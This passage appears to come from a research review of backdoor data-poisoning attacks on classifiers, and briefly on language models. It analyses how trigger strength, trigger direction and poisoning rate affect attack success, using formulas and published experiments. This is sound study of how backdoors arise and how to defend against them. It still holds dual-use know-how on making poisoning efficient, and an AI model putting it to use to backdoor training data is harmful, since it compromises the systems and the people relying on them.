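Suppose u points along the trigger direction, adjusted for the spread of the data. The poisoned examples have an average squared value of about A², far above that of the ordinary examples. Training makes β negative and roughly proportional to πA², so large values push the score towards the target label. At test time, the neuron squares the displacement again, which gives another factor of A², so the score changes in proportion to πA⁴.

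If π becomes 100 times smaller, A⁴ has to become 100 times larger, so the trigger only has to be 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger. The required α is now proportional to π^(−1/4). The formula for the attack success rate has the same form as before, with q/(q + 4) replacing e/(e + 2), where q = πA⁴. The ceiling for very small π is the same.

The table uses these formulas to calculate the strength needed for 90% success when S = 1.5, in standard deviations.

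| Poisoned share of the positive class | Linear classifier | Classifier with a detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

The detector lowers the required trigger strength by a factor of 4 at the higher poisoning rate and 13 at the lower one. It helps less with weak triggers. Below about 1.4 standard deviations, the squared term adds less to the success rate than the linear term does. In both classifiers, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to π² or smaller, so it is negligible when poisoned examples are rare.

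The linear classifier represents a network whose internal features stay fixed while it learns how to combine them. The comparison therefore predicts that a network needs stronger triggers when its early layers are frozen. Consistent with this, Abad and colleagues' mostly frozen networks failed to learn many opaque patches, while the fully trainable networks in *TrojanZoo* learned much weaker ones.

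The main idealisation is that Seddik and Seddik choose u themselves, whereas a real network has to find the trigger direction during training. They calculate that the detector dominates once its overlap with the trigger exceeds about π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 32% at π = 1%. With 784 inputs, as in MNIST, a random direction typically has an overlap of only 3.6%.

When they trained all the parameters together by gradient descent, the overlap reached 95% of the maximum for a trigger of 4 standard deviations and 64% for one of 16, both well above what the detector needs. However, this check used π = 10% and the exact data distribution, which is like having unlimited examples. It doesn't show that training can find the direction from a handful of poisoned examples, where the π^(−1/4) law would matter most. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional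 Neural Networks*, study a two-layer convolutional network, which is closer to a real image classifier.

### What the experiments confirm

Seddik and Seddik compared their formulas with trained models for three pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They estimated each pair's means and covariance (how the pixel values vary together), then fitted the models to 10,000 artificial examples drawn from normal distributions with those statistics, rather than to the pictures themselves.

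The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the model with a detector. This confirms that the formulas work for finite samples, but not that they describe real images. The poisoned share ranged from 1% (about 50 examples) to 36% of the positive class. The experiment did not test the much lower rates, where the two formulas differ most.

A separate results table appears to show a larger difference. All the figures from it below are percentages for π = 1%, with the feature-learning model before the slash and the model without feature learning after it.

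| Data | Clean accuracy | Attack success, α = 1 | Attack success, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93 / 93 | 8 / 8 | 70 / 33 |
| MNIST | 97 / 85 | 97 / 15 | 100 / 59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97 / 94 | 95 / 7 | 99 / 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71 / 66 | 53 / 33 | 99 / 42 |

On MNIST, the weak trigger succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. The model without feature learning also misclassified 15% of ordinary examples. On the other datasets at α = 1, the success rates without feature learning were also close to the error rates on ordinary examples, so these models had hardly learned the trigger.

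In the mathematical model, both classifiers should have nearly the same clean accuracy, but on MNIST they differ by 12 percentage points. The 100% success rate at α = 5 also exceeds the theory's ceiling of about 99.2% for a model with 97% clean accuracy. Seddik and Seddik attribute the figures to the quadratic neuron and the linear model, but the table labels the two columns "rich" and "lazy", their terms for neural networks trained with and without feature learning in another experiment. The figures may come from those networks.

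In that experiment, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the same network when it could learn features, at every poisoning rate and on all four datasets. This supports the claim that feature learning makes backdoors easier to plant. Seddik and Seddik don't report exponents for the networks, so the experiment doesn't test the π^(−1/4) law.

An earlier experiment suggests that the trigger strength needed can fall faster than either law predicts as the number of poisoned pictures grows. Turner and colleagues found that a pixel shift of 64 failed with 75 poisoned pictures, while a shift of 16 worked with 300. Quadrupling the number of poisoned pictures therefore lowered the workable strength by a factor of at least 4, whereas the linear law predicts a factor of 2 and the detector law predicts 1.4. The model doesn't match their set-up exactly, because their poisoned pictures had true labels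 and altered content, but neither exponent should be treated as a general rule for networks.

### Whether the model explains a constant poison count

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes. The π^(−1/4) law makes this finding less surprising but doesn't reproduce it.

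If the number of poisoned examples stays constant while the dataset grows 20-fold, roughly the range in Souly and colleagues' study, the poisoned share falls to one-twentieth. A linear classifier would then need a trigger 20^(1/2) ≈ 4.5 times stronger, and one with a detector would need a trigger 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times stronger. But the study used the same trigger throughout. Under both laws, a fixed trigger requires a fixed poisoned share, so 20 times as much data would require 20 times as many poisoned examples.

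The model couldn't have produced a count rule in any case, because it minimises the average loss over an unlimited supply of data, so its formulas include the proportions of the three clusters but not the number of examples. Larger language models might respond more strongly to the same trigger, which would mean a larger A. That could make up the missing factor of 2.1, but it is an extra assumption.

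A more general result suggests another way for a count rule to arise. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, don't assume a particular classifier. They consider any method that learns the probability of each label, and suppose that a share ρ of the whole training set, drawn from both classes, carries the trigger and the target label. For squared error, their bound is

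error on triggered inputs ≤ r/ρ + C × h/ρ

Here r is the average error on data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples as the training set, and C is a constant. The quantity h is the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger direction. This probability is small when few clean examples look like triggered ones. The bound also requires the trigger to be long enough if it points partly along the difference between the classes.

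The first term, r/ρ, depends on how quickly the method learns. For some standard methods, r is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The term is then proportional to 1/(ρn), so it stays constant if the poison count, ρn, is fixed. If r falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, the poison count must grow with the square root of the dataset size to keep the term constant. In both cases, the required poisoning rate falls as the dataset grows.

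The second term, h/ρ, limits how weak the trigger can be. For normally distributed data, keeping h equal to ρ requires a trigger 10.3 standard deviations long when ρ is 1% and 15.6 when ρ is 0.01%. When poisoned examples are 100 times rarer, the trigger therefore has to be only about 1.5 times as strong, compared with 3.2 times for the detector and 10 times for the linear classifier. A more flexible learner needs a smaller increase in trigger strength as poisoned examples become rarer because it can draw a boundary around the triggered examples without changing its predictions elsewhere.

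This is only a possible explanation of the language-model results. The bound gives sufficient conditions for low error, so a backdoor might succeed without meeting them. It also doesn't guarantee that a large network trained by gradient descent will learn at the required rate.

### Why success can fall as the training trigger gets stronger

In the models so far, a stronger trigger always helps because the test trigger gets stronger too. Flynn and colleagues keep the test trigger fixed and vary only the training trigger. They point out that the test trigger often has a practical limit, such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign, while the attacker can freely choose the training trigger.

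They study linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, when the number of inputs is comparable to the number of training examples. The poisoned share φ is a fraction of the whole training set, so it corresponds to π/2 in Seddik and Seddik's model. For squared error, the average weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction has the form

h(α) = aα/(b + cα²)

where a, b and c are positive and don't depend on α. When α is small, the weight grows in proportion to it. When α is large, the α² in the denominator dominates and the weight falls.

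The fall occurs because the classifier only has to give the poisoned examples a score near their label. If they lie twice as far out, half the weight is enough. The test trigger stays the same, so it changes the score by half as much. With logistic loss, which is more common for classification, the weight also falls towards zero and is at most proportional to (log α)/α.

The peak for squared error is at

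α*² = (1 + τm)/(τφg(1 + τ(1 − φ)m))

Here m measures how well separated the classes are, g is larger when the data vary less along the trigger direction, and τ is a correction for the limited amount of data. When φ is small, 1 − φ is close to 1 and the two brackets nearly cancel, which leaves

α* ≈ 1/√(τφg)

The trigger strength at the peak is therefore proportional to φ^(−1/2), so if poisoned examples become 100 times rarer, the best training trigger is 10 times stronger. When the weight penalty is negligible, τg equals T² and the peak is at A = 1/√φ standard deviations, or about 4.5 when 5% of the data carry the trigger.

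In this simplified case, the linear models in the two papers give the same weight along the trigger direction, proportional to φA/(1 + φA²). The models multiply this weight by different quantities at test time. The next table uses φ = 5%.

| Training strength A | Effect of a fixed test trigger, as a share of its peak | Effect of a matched test trigger, as a share of its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 5% |
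| 2 | 75% | 17% |
| 4.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 95% |

The weight falls by more than half as trigger strength rises from 4.5 to 20, but the effect of a matched test trigger still grows because the trigger itself becomes more than four times stronger. This reconciles Flynn and colleagues' result with the many sweeps in which stronger triggers always helped, since those sweeps changed the training and test triggers together.

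Choosing the training trigger freely doesn't change the linear model's trade-off between test trigger strength and poisoning rate. The height of the peak is proportional to √φ, so even with the best training strength, the test trigger must still grow in proportion to φ^(−1/2) as poisoned examples become rarer.

Lin and colleagues varied training and test opacity separately, and their grids show both patterns in real networks. The grids can also be used to compare the linear and squared responses. After training with a very strong trigger, the linear classifier gives ordinary positive examples an average score of S²/(1 + S²) and triggered examples an average of −1. The score falls linearly from the first value to the second as the test trigger gets stronger. It crosses zero, where success is 50%, at a fraction S²/(1 + 2S²) of the training strength. This fraction is 41% when S = 1.5 and approaches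 50% as the classes become better separated.

With the quadratic detector, the score falls with the square of the test strength, so the crossing point is the square root of that fraction. It is 64% when S = 1.5 and approaches 71%. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues' networks reached 50% success at 43% to 52% of their training opacity, which is closer to the linear prediction. Real networks can learn features and still respond to a trigger roughly in proportion to its strength. This casts some doubt on the exponent of −1/4, which depends on the neuron squaring its input. Seddik and Seddik leave other kinds of neuron to future work.

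### The ResNet-18 test

To check whether the peak appears outside linear models, Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They used about 9,600 training images and a poisoning rate of 5%. For the trigger, they added a 2 × 2 patch to the existing pixel values in the top left corner. They trained with 20 trigger strengths from 0 to 1.5, always tested at a strength of 0.5, and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

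These strengths are Euclidean lengths of the change to the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. The patch changes 12 values (four pixels in three colour channels), so a strength of 0.5 shifts each value by 0.5/√12 ≈ 0.14, or about 37 on the 0–255 scale. The strongest training trigger shifted each value by about 110 on the 0–255 scale.

As in the theory, attack success peaked at an intermediate trigger strength in training and then declined. Logistic regression on the same two classes gave the same pattern on both the real images and artificial data with matching statistics. This is stronger evidence than Seddik and Seddik's fitted curves because it includes real images and a deep network. It supports the shape of the curve but not the φ^(−1/2) law for the peak's location, because the poisoning rate was fixed at 5%.

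Flynn and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0 to 50% on artificial data. Adding poisoned examples increased the weight on the trigger direction when the training triggers were weak, but could reduce it when they were very strong. With very strong triggers, the classifier already fits the poisoned examples well, so adding more mainly weakens what it has learned about the ordinary classes. A lower weight doesn't necessarily mean a lower attack success rate, because the trigger then needs less weight to overcome the ordinary features.

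Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger in the ResNet-18 and logistic regression experiments. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that fainter training triggers tended to reduce clean accuracy more.

Seddik and Seddik find almost no such loss of accuracy because they assume unlimited data. In their model, the average score of an ordinary example and the spread of the scores shrink together, which leaves accuracy unchanged. With limited data, part of the spread comes from random errors in the weights and doesn't shrink. Flynn and colleagues calculate that this part made up about 20% of the variance in their CIFAR-10 logistic regression, which had 3,072 inputs and about 9,600 training pictures.

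### Which trigger direction works best

Two triggers of the same length can point in different directions, just as two different patterns can change the same pixels by the same total amount. According to all three theories, a trigger works best in the direction in which ordinary data vary least, although Seddik and Seddik describe their result as the opposite.

Their formula makes the required trigger strength proportional to 1/T, where T is the square root of vᵀΣ⁻¹v and Σ is the covariance of the data within a class. If v is one of the main directions of variation, T is 1 divided by the standard deviation along it. For example, if the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, T is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second, so the low-variance direction needs a trigger only a quarter as strong. This contradicts the paper's statement that T is large where the data already vary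 and that triggers in high-variance directions can be weaker.

In their experiments, Seddik and Seddik placed the trigger in the direction of greatest variance to simulate a stealthy attacker. According to their formula, this direction requires the strongest trigger at every poisoning rate. The choice doesn't change the exponents, so the comparison between the two classifiers still holds.

Flynn and colleagues proved that, for squared error, the best trigger direction is the one with the smallest variance. A linear classifier can put a large weight on such a direction without adding much variation to the scores of ordinary examples. They then tested 20 directions in ResNet-18, from very low to very high variance, with a trigger strength of 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack worked best in low-variance directions.

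Wang, Xian and colleagues' result also applies to data that aren't normally distributed. For a trigger of fixed length, the best direction is the one in which ordinary examples become rare most quickly with distance from their class mean. For normal distributions, this is again the direction of lowest variance. For example, if a trigger is 8 standard deviations long, about 4.6% of ordinary examples lie more than a quarter of its length from the mean, measured along the trigger's direction. If the same trigger pointed in a direction with half the standard deviation, only 0.006% would lie that far from the mean.

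If the data don't vary at all in some direction, as with pixels that are always black, their theory allows an arbitrarily small trigger to succeed. The theory leaves out some limits of real training. In Flynn and colleagues' model, the penalty on large weights prevents the classifier from amplifying a tiny signal indefinitely. Lin and colleagues' small white patch failed on MNIST at opacity 0.1, despite the black background.

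According to the theories, a trigger stands out if its pixel shift is large compared with the ordinary variation in the same direction. This is a more precise measure of salience than the length of the shift alone, and it could explain why triggers with pixel shifts of equal length work differently.

But in 2020, Truong and colleagues' low-variance trigger almost always failed on NasNet, perhaps partly because they hadn't matched its strength to that of their other triggers. They also fine-tuned networks pretrained on photographs, whereas Flynn and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Pretrained early layers may suppress patterns that rarely vary in photographs, so a trigger that is conspicuous in the pixel values could be faint in the later layers. Running the 20-direction test on a pretrained network would show whether pretraining is the reason.

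## Measurements of how fast triggers are learned and what they compete with

Attack success rates describe a network after training, so two triggers can both reach 100% even if the network learned one in its first pass through the data and the other only after learning its ordinary task. This difference matters for the ease-of-fit account, under which a rule that easily lowers the loss should gain influence early in training.

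### Giving poisoned examples gradually more weight

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how readily a classifier learns a backdoor by controlling how much the poisoned examples count. A journal version followed in 2024. Their classifiers minimise

L(clean examples) + β × L(poisoned examples) + λ × Ω(w)

Here w stands for the classifier's weights, Ω is a penalty that grows with their size, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. β sets how much the poisoned examples count in training, from not at all at β = 0 to fully at β = 1. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, for each value of β. Each point on the curve comes from a fully trained classifier rather than a step in one training run. A steep drop near β = 0 means the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples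 barely count.

For simple classifiers, Cinà and colleagues calculate the slope at β = 0 without retraining. At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero. As β rises, the weights have to shift to keep it there, which gives

slope = −g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(poison)

The two g terms are the gradients of the loss on triggered test inputs and on poisoned training examples. H contains the second derivatives of the total loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The resulting slope is then rescaled to θ = −(2/π) arctan(slope). A θ near 0 means the classifier isn't learning the backdoor, and a θ near 1 means it learns the backdoor very readily.

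For a linear classifier with logistic loss, the gradient for one example is the input multiplied by the remaining error. The slope therefore contains the same product of displacement and error as Seddik and Seddik's formula. The trigger appears in both gradients, so doubling its strength roughly quadruples its contribution. The slope is steeper in directions where clean data vary little, because H is small there. A larger λ increases H and makes the slope flatter.

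The poisoning rate affects the slope partly by definition, because the slope adds up the influence of every poisoned example. Doubling the number of similar poisoned examples should therefore roughly double the slope.

### How trigger size, visibility and model complexity change the slope

Cinà and colleagues trained logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines (SVMs, which find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes). They trained each classifier on 1,500 pictures to separate two classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or aeroplanes and frogs. They first converted colour photographs into features with a pretrained AlexNet.

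| Property | Change | Effect on the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Patch width | 3 to 6 pixels on MNIST, 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10 | steeper, especially in complex models |
| Visibility of a whole-picture pattern | largest allowed change from 10 to 75 | steeper |
| Poisoning rate | 1%, 10%, 20% | steeper as the rate rises |
| Penalty on large weights | larger λ | flatter |
| Curvature of an SVM's boundary | less curved | flatter |

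The loss on clean test images stayed almost constant in flexible enough models. Some settings of the penalty and curvature gave a classifier high clean accuracy while the backdoor mostly failed. Fewer settings did this when the trigger was larger or more visible.

Cinà and colleagues explain this by tracking the weights. In linear classifiers, the weights had to grow for the backdoor to be learned, and the large new weights were at the trigger's position. A strong penalty limits that growth. SVMs with sharply curved boundaries could learn the trigger without their weights growing much.

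A simple model can still learn a backdoor if many training examples are poisoned. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST had an attack success rate above 99% at a 20% poisoning rate, while its clean accuracy fell by only 3.3 percentage points.

The slope is less informative for neural networks. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes and estimated the slope by comparing β = 0 with β = 0.01.

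| Network | Poisoning rate | Epochs | Slope θ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 52.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 72.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 80.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 94.4% |

Larger networks, longer training and higher poisoning rates all raised the success rate. But after ten epochs, ResNet-18 had the same slope at both poisoning rates, even though its success rates were 41.6% and 88.0%. The rescaling also compresses large differences, turning raw slopes of about −141 and −796 into 0.9955 and 0.9992.

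Undoing the rescaling shows why a steep slope can accompany a mediocre success rate. For ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning and ten epochs, the loss on triggered pictures fell by about 1.4 at β = 0.01, 5.0 at β = 0.1 and 6.5 at β = 1, so more than three-quarters of the fall came in the first tenth of β's range. But raising the probability of the attacker's label from 0.1% to 10% cuts the loss by 4.6, and the network can still predict another label. The slope measures how fast the network loses confidence in the old label, which is only the first stage of learning a working backdoor.

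### How quickly the loss on poisoned examples falls

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 with nine attacks at a 10% rate, trained a small convolutional network on each version, and compared the average loss on poisoned and clean examples after every epoch.

For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks were SIG, which adds a wave pattern to correctly labeled images, and FC and LBA, which work on the network's internal features. With a plain patch as the trigger, the loss on poisoned examples also fell faster as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5% and 10%.

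Li, Koren and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster, but their success rates fit this only loosely. FC was learned slowly and had the lowest final success rate of the nine attacks, 88.5%, but SIG and LBA were also learned slowly and ended above 99%. With 10% of the data poisoned, a network apparently has time to learn even the slower triggers. At a 1% poisoning rate, SIG's success rate fell to 62.1%, while the four dirty-label attacks they tested stayed above 97%.

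A low loss is also ambiguous for clean-label attacks, because the model can predict the label from the picture's own content without learning the trigger. CL, the altered-picture attack of Turner and colleagues, was among the six attacks whose loss vanished within two epochs at a 10% poisoning rate, but its success rate at a 1% poisoning rate was only 54.4%.

Many clean pictures are also easy to learn, so their losses overlap with those of poisoned pictures, which averages hide. After 20 epochs, Li, Koren and colleagues took the 1% of CIFAR-10 training examples with the lowest loss and found that 26% of them carried the patch. Since 10% of all examples carried it, low loss was only a weak sign of poisoning by then. The share was 21% on a set of ImageNet photographs and 89% on traffic signs. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) likewise found that networks generally learn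 poisoned examples more easily, but that some clean examples end with a similar loss.

*BackdoorBench* repeated the comparison across several poisoning rates and trigger strengths. In most cases the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and the difference grew as the poisoning rate or trigger strength increased. Once the network had learned a poisoned example, it rarely got it wrong again. The exception was a small patch. Its training loss on poisoned examples was no lower than on clean ones, although the finished backdoor worked well. *BackdoorBench* suggests that random cropping during training cut the patch off, leaving ordinary pictures with false labels. Li, Koren and colleagues trained without this augmentation, which may be why they saw no such delay with their patch.

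*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports a more serious exception, in which the order reverses. It added cover samples, which are pictures that carry the trigger but keep their true labels, and the network then tended to fit the clean examples first. The trigger looks the same with or without cover samples, so its visibility can't explain the reversal. Cover samples make the trigger an unreliable predictor of the label, because some triggered pictures have the target label and others don't.

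Weak attacks can also make it less clear whether a network learns the backdoor before clean features. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) found that weak backdoors were harder to distinguish from clean features that a network also learns easily. The early finding that networks learn backdoors first therefore holds for strong, consistent triggers, and how fast a backdoor is learned depends on what else in the data is easy to learn.

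### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, so every poisoned picture was a plausible photograph of a cat in a hat. Adding a hat to pictures of other classes then skewed the trained model's predictions towards cats.

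Their second example involves no poisoning. Pasting a tennis ball onto a picture can make a model trained on ordinary ImageNet data classify it as "tennis ball". They point out that the ball is a backdoor trigger by most definitions. Someone with only the training set cannot tell who put a pattern there, or why.

They therefore propose an assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and define strength by its effect on the model. A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Its support is the set of training examples that have the property. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other training examples also have it. The output they use is the classification margin, which measures how clearly the given label beats its rivals. The strength at k is

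s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is how much one more example of it improves a model's recognition of that feature. One more picture of a rare dog breed may noticeably improve recognition of that breed, while one more picture containing sky adds almost nothing.

Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The margin on triggered images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in a network's half, while the margin on clean images didn't change.

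They suppose that p examples carry the trigger and that each network trains on a random share α of the data. The trigger's strength at k = αp must then exceed, by some fixed amount, that of every other feature with a support of p examples. They justify this by the attack's success. g(0) is low without poisoning and g(p) is high with all p poisoned examples, so the strength must be large somewhere between k = 0 and k = p.

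That argument doesn't guarantee that the strength is large at αp. The strengths from k = 0 to p − 1 add up to g(p) − g(0). If a network learns a trigger fully from a few examples, nearly all of the strength lies at small k, because later examples add almost nothing. This happened in one of the paper's eight experiments. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, and the measured strength was essentially zero. The paper's score then ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time, where 50% is chance. Training on 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned pictures, raised the figure to 99.3%. In the other seven experiments it was at least 97%.

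Strength and the backdoor learning slope both measure much the same thing, which is how a network responds to more poisoning. The slope describes the response to a small increase in the weight of all the poisoned examples, starting from zero, while strength describes the response to adding one poisoned example, however many there already are. Neither depends directly on what the trigger looks like, so they can show that a network learns one trigger more readily than another, but not why.

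### How networks trade reliability against availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studied why a network relies on one feature when another would predict the label better. It distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which covers whatever else makes it easy for a model to extract and use, such as its size.

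Each example in their artificial data has two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature, and the sign of each tends to match the label. The core feature's sign matches 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature's sign matches at most that often. Each feature is multiplied by its own factor a, called its amplification, and the results are added to the input along two random directions. Raising a makes a feature larger in the input but no more reliable, because its random variation grows by the same factor.

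They compared what each trained network relied on with what the best possible classifier would use. Their main results were:

- When both features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more amplified one.
- With enough amplification, networks preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive.
- Deeper networks had a larger bias towards the shortcut, and networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias than linear ones.

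Another version of the test used pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two hidden numbers. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, and with an availability ratio of four it did so even when the larger shape was the less reliable predictor. The shapes appeared in random places, so a fixed position can't explain this reliance. In a set of bird photographs, shrinking the background or removing its colour helped networks classify the bird when the background was misleading.

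Their theory gives a simple rule for the trade-off. In a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a × μ. Here a is the feature's amplification and μ is its average distance from zero in standard deviations, so its predictivity is Φ(μ). Predictivities of 90%, 85% and 60% correspond to μ of 1.28, 1.04 and 0.25. A feature that is right 85% of the time would need about 1.24 times the amplification to match one that is right 90% of the time, and a feature that is right 60% of the time would need about five times. The effect only appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, and the proof relies on several approximations, so the rule indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

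In the same theory, linear networks have no availability bias. This is compatible with the linear backdoor models, in which trigger strength matters a great deal, because "stronger" means something different in each. Amplifying a feature in Hermann and colleagues' setup also scales its noise, and a linear classifier can cancel the change with a smaller weight. Making a patch more opaque strengthens the trigger relative to the ordinary variation in those pixels, which stays the same. Fewer clean pictures then resemble triggered ones, so the trigger also becomes a more reliable sign of the target label.

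*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) similarly found that making a shortcut more predictive also increased its measured availability. So availability is hard to measure separately from predictiveness in a trained network, even though it is easy to vary separately in artificial data.

These experiments are about shortcuts, which usually help predict the label of every example. A backdoor trigger appears in only a small share of examples, and its absence gives almost no information about the label. The trade-off may be different when one feature is rare but predicts the label almost perfectly when present.

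### Where the two accounts predict different results

The table compares the accounts' predictions for the changes made in the earlier experiments. The ease-of-fit predictions assume that a fainter trigger is harder to fit because it needs larger weights.

| Change | Salience account predicts | Ease-of-fit account predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher contrast or opacity, with matched triggers | easier to learn | easier to learn | easier, often with a sharp threshold |
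| Larger patch, with matched triggers | easier | easier | usually easier until success nears 100% |
| Location varies during training | no change | more examples needed | more needed at low counts, but a stronger backdoor above about 300 pictures |
| Location changes only at test time | still works | fails if the rule includes the location | often failed after 2–3 pixels in convolutional networks |
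| True labels instead of false ones | no change | much harder | much harder, unless the pictures are hard to classify |
| All-to-all instead of all-to-one mapping | no change | harder | both nearly perfect on MNIST, with no test at low counts |
| Much stronger training trigger, with the test trigger fixed | success keeps rising | success falls beyond some point | success peaked, then fell |

Contrast and size don't separate the accounts, although they are the properties that experimenters vary most often. Both accounts also allow for thresholds.

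The clearest difference is between triggers on images that keep their true labels, which are learned less well, and triggers on relabelled images. Newer figures agree with the earlier ones. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments at a 5% poisoning rate, dirty-label triggers cut accuracy on triggered images from about 87% to 13% or less. Clean-label triggers on otherwise unaltered images left it at 72%, and adding adversarial perturbations lowered it to 42%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* poisoned 10% of the target class and reports success rates of 48.2% for the clean-label attack SIG and 1.8% for another, CL. The CL figure is far below the 54.4% in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, so clean-label results depend heavily on the set-up.

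The effect of location is harder to interpret when the trigger moves only at test time. *BackdoorBench* trained networks with a patch in one of five places and tested each network with the patch in all five. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the patch in the top left corner also worked with the patch in the top right, but not in the bottom corners. Random left-to-right flips during training would produce this pattern, because they show the network the patch in both top corners. The pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so flips may not be the whole explanation.

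A defender of the salience account could also reply that it describes how a network learns a trigger, not how the backdoor generalises to other positions. The same reply applies to excessive training strength. *BackdoorBench* found, as Lin and colleagues did later, that very strong training triggers could stop the backdoor from responding to weaker ones, even though the network had learned the training trigger well. The two mismatched rows therefore count against salience as a theory of attack success, but much less against it as a theory of learning.

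A mathematical argument partly fills the gap in the experiments on the all-to-all mapping. Cinà and colleagues gave each class its own trigger because a linear model can't tie one trigger to two classes. In such a model, a trigger that adds the same values to every picture changes each class's score by the same amount on every picture. It can push all the 7s towards "1", but the same change can't also push the 1s towards "7", so the linear model can't learn the swap however bright the trigger is. This shows that a more visible trigger can't make up for a model's inability to fit a mapping, but it doesn't show how many more examples a deep network would need.

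### Whether salience is one cause of easy fitting

The accounts need not conflict. In the linear formulas, salience and the remaining error together determine how easily a model can fit a trigger rule. Neither was enough alone in the experiments. Large, visible triggers failed on easily classified pictures with true labels, and black patches in MNIST's black corners failed despite consistent labels.

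A trigger can also be easy to fit without being conspicuous. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that, for linear models with more weights than they need to fit the data, a randomly chosen direction is very likely to work as a trigger, even though it has no special colour, shape or position. This is probably because the clean examples leave the model's weight in that direction largely free, so the model can use it for the trigger with little effect on its other predictions. If the direction is called salient because the clean data hardly vary along it, then salience means room for the model to fit a new rule, which is hard to distinguish from the ease-of-fit account.

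Salience alone can't easily explain why cover samples reversed the order of learning, since they change only how consistently the trigger predicts the label and leave its appearance the same. Salience could still have an effect that doesn't pass through the loss. An experimenter could test this by comparing a faint trigger on many pictures with a strong trigger on fewer, adjusting the counts until both had the same backdoor learning curve. If the strong trigger still produced a more reliable backdoor on matched test pictures, ease of fit would not fully explain the difference. None of these studies matched triggers in this way.
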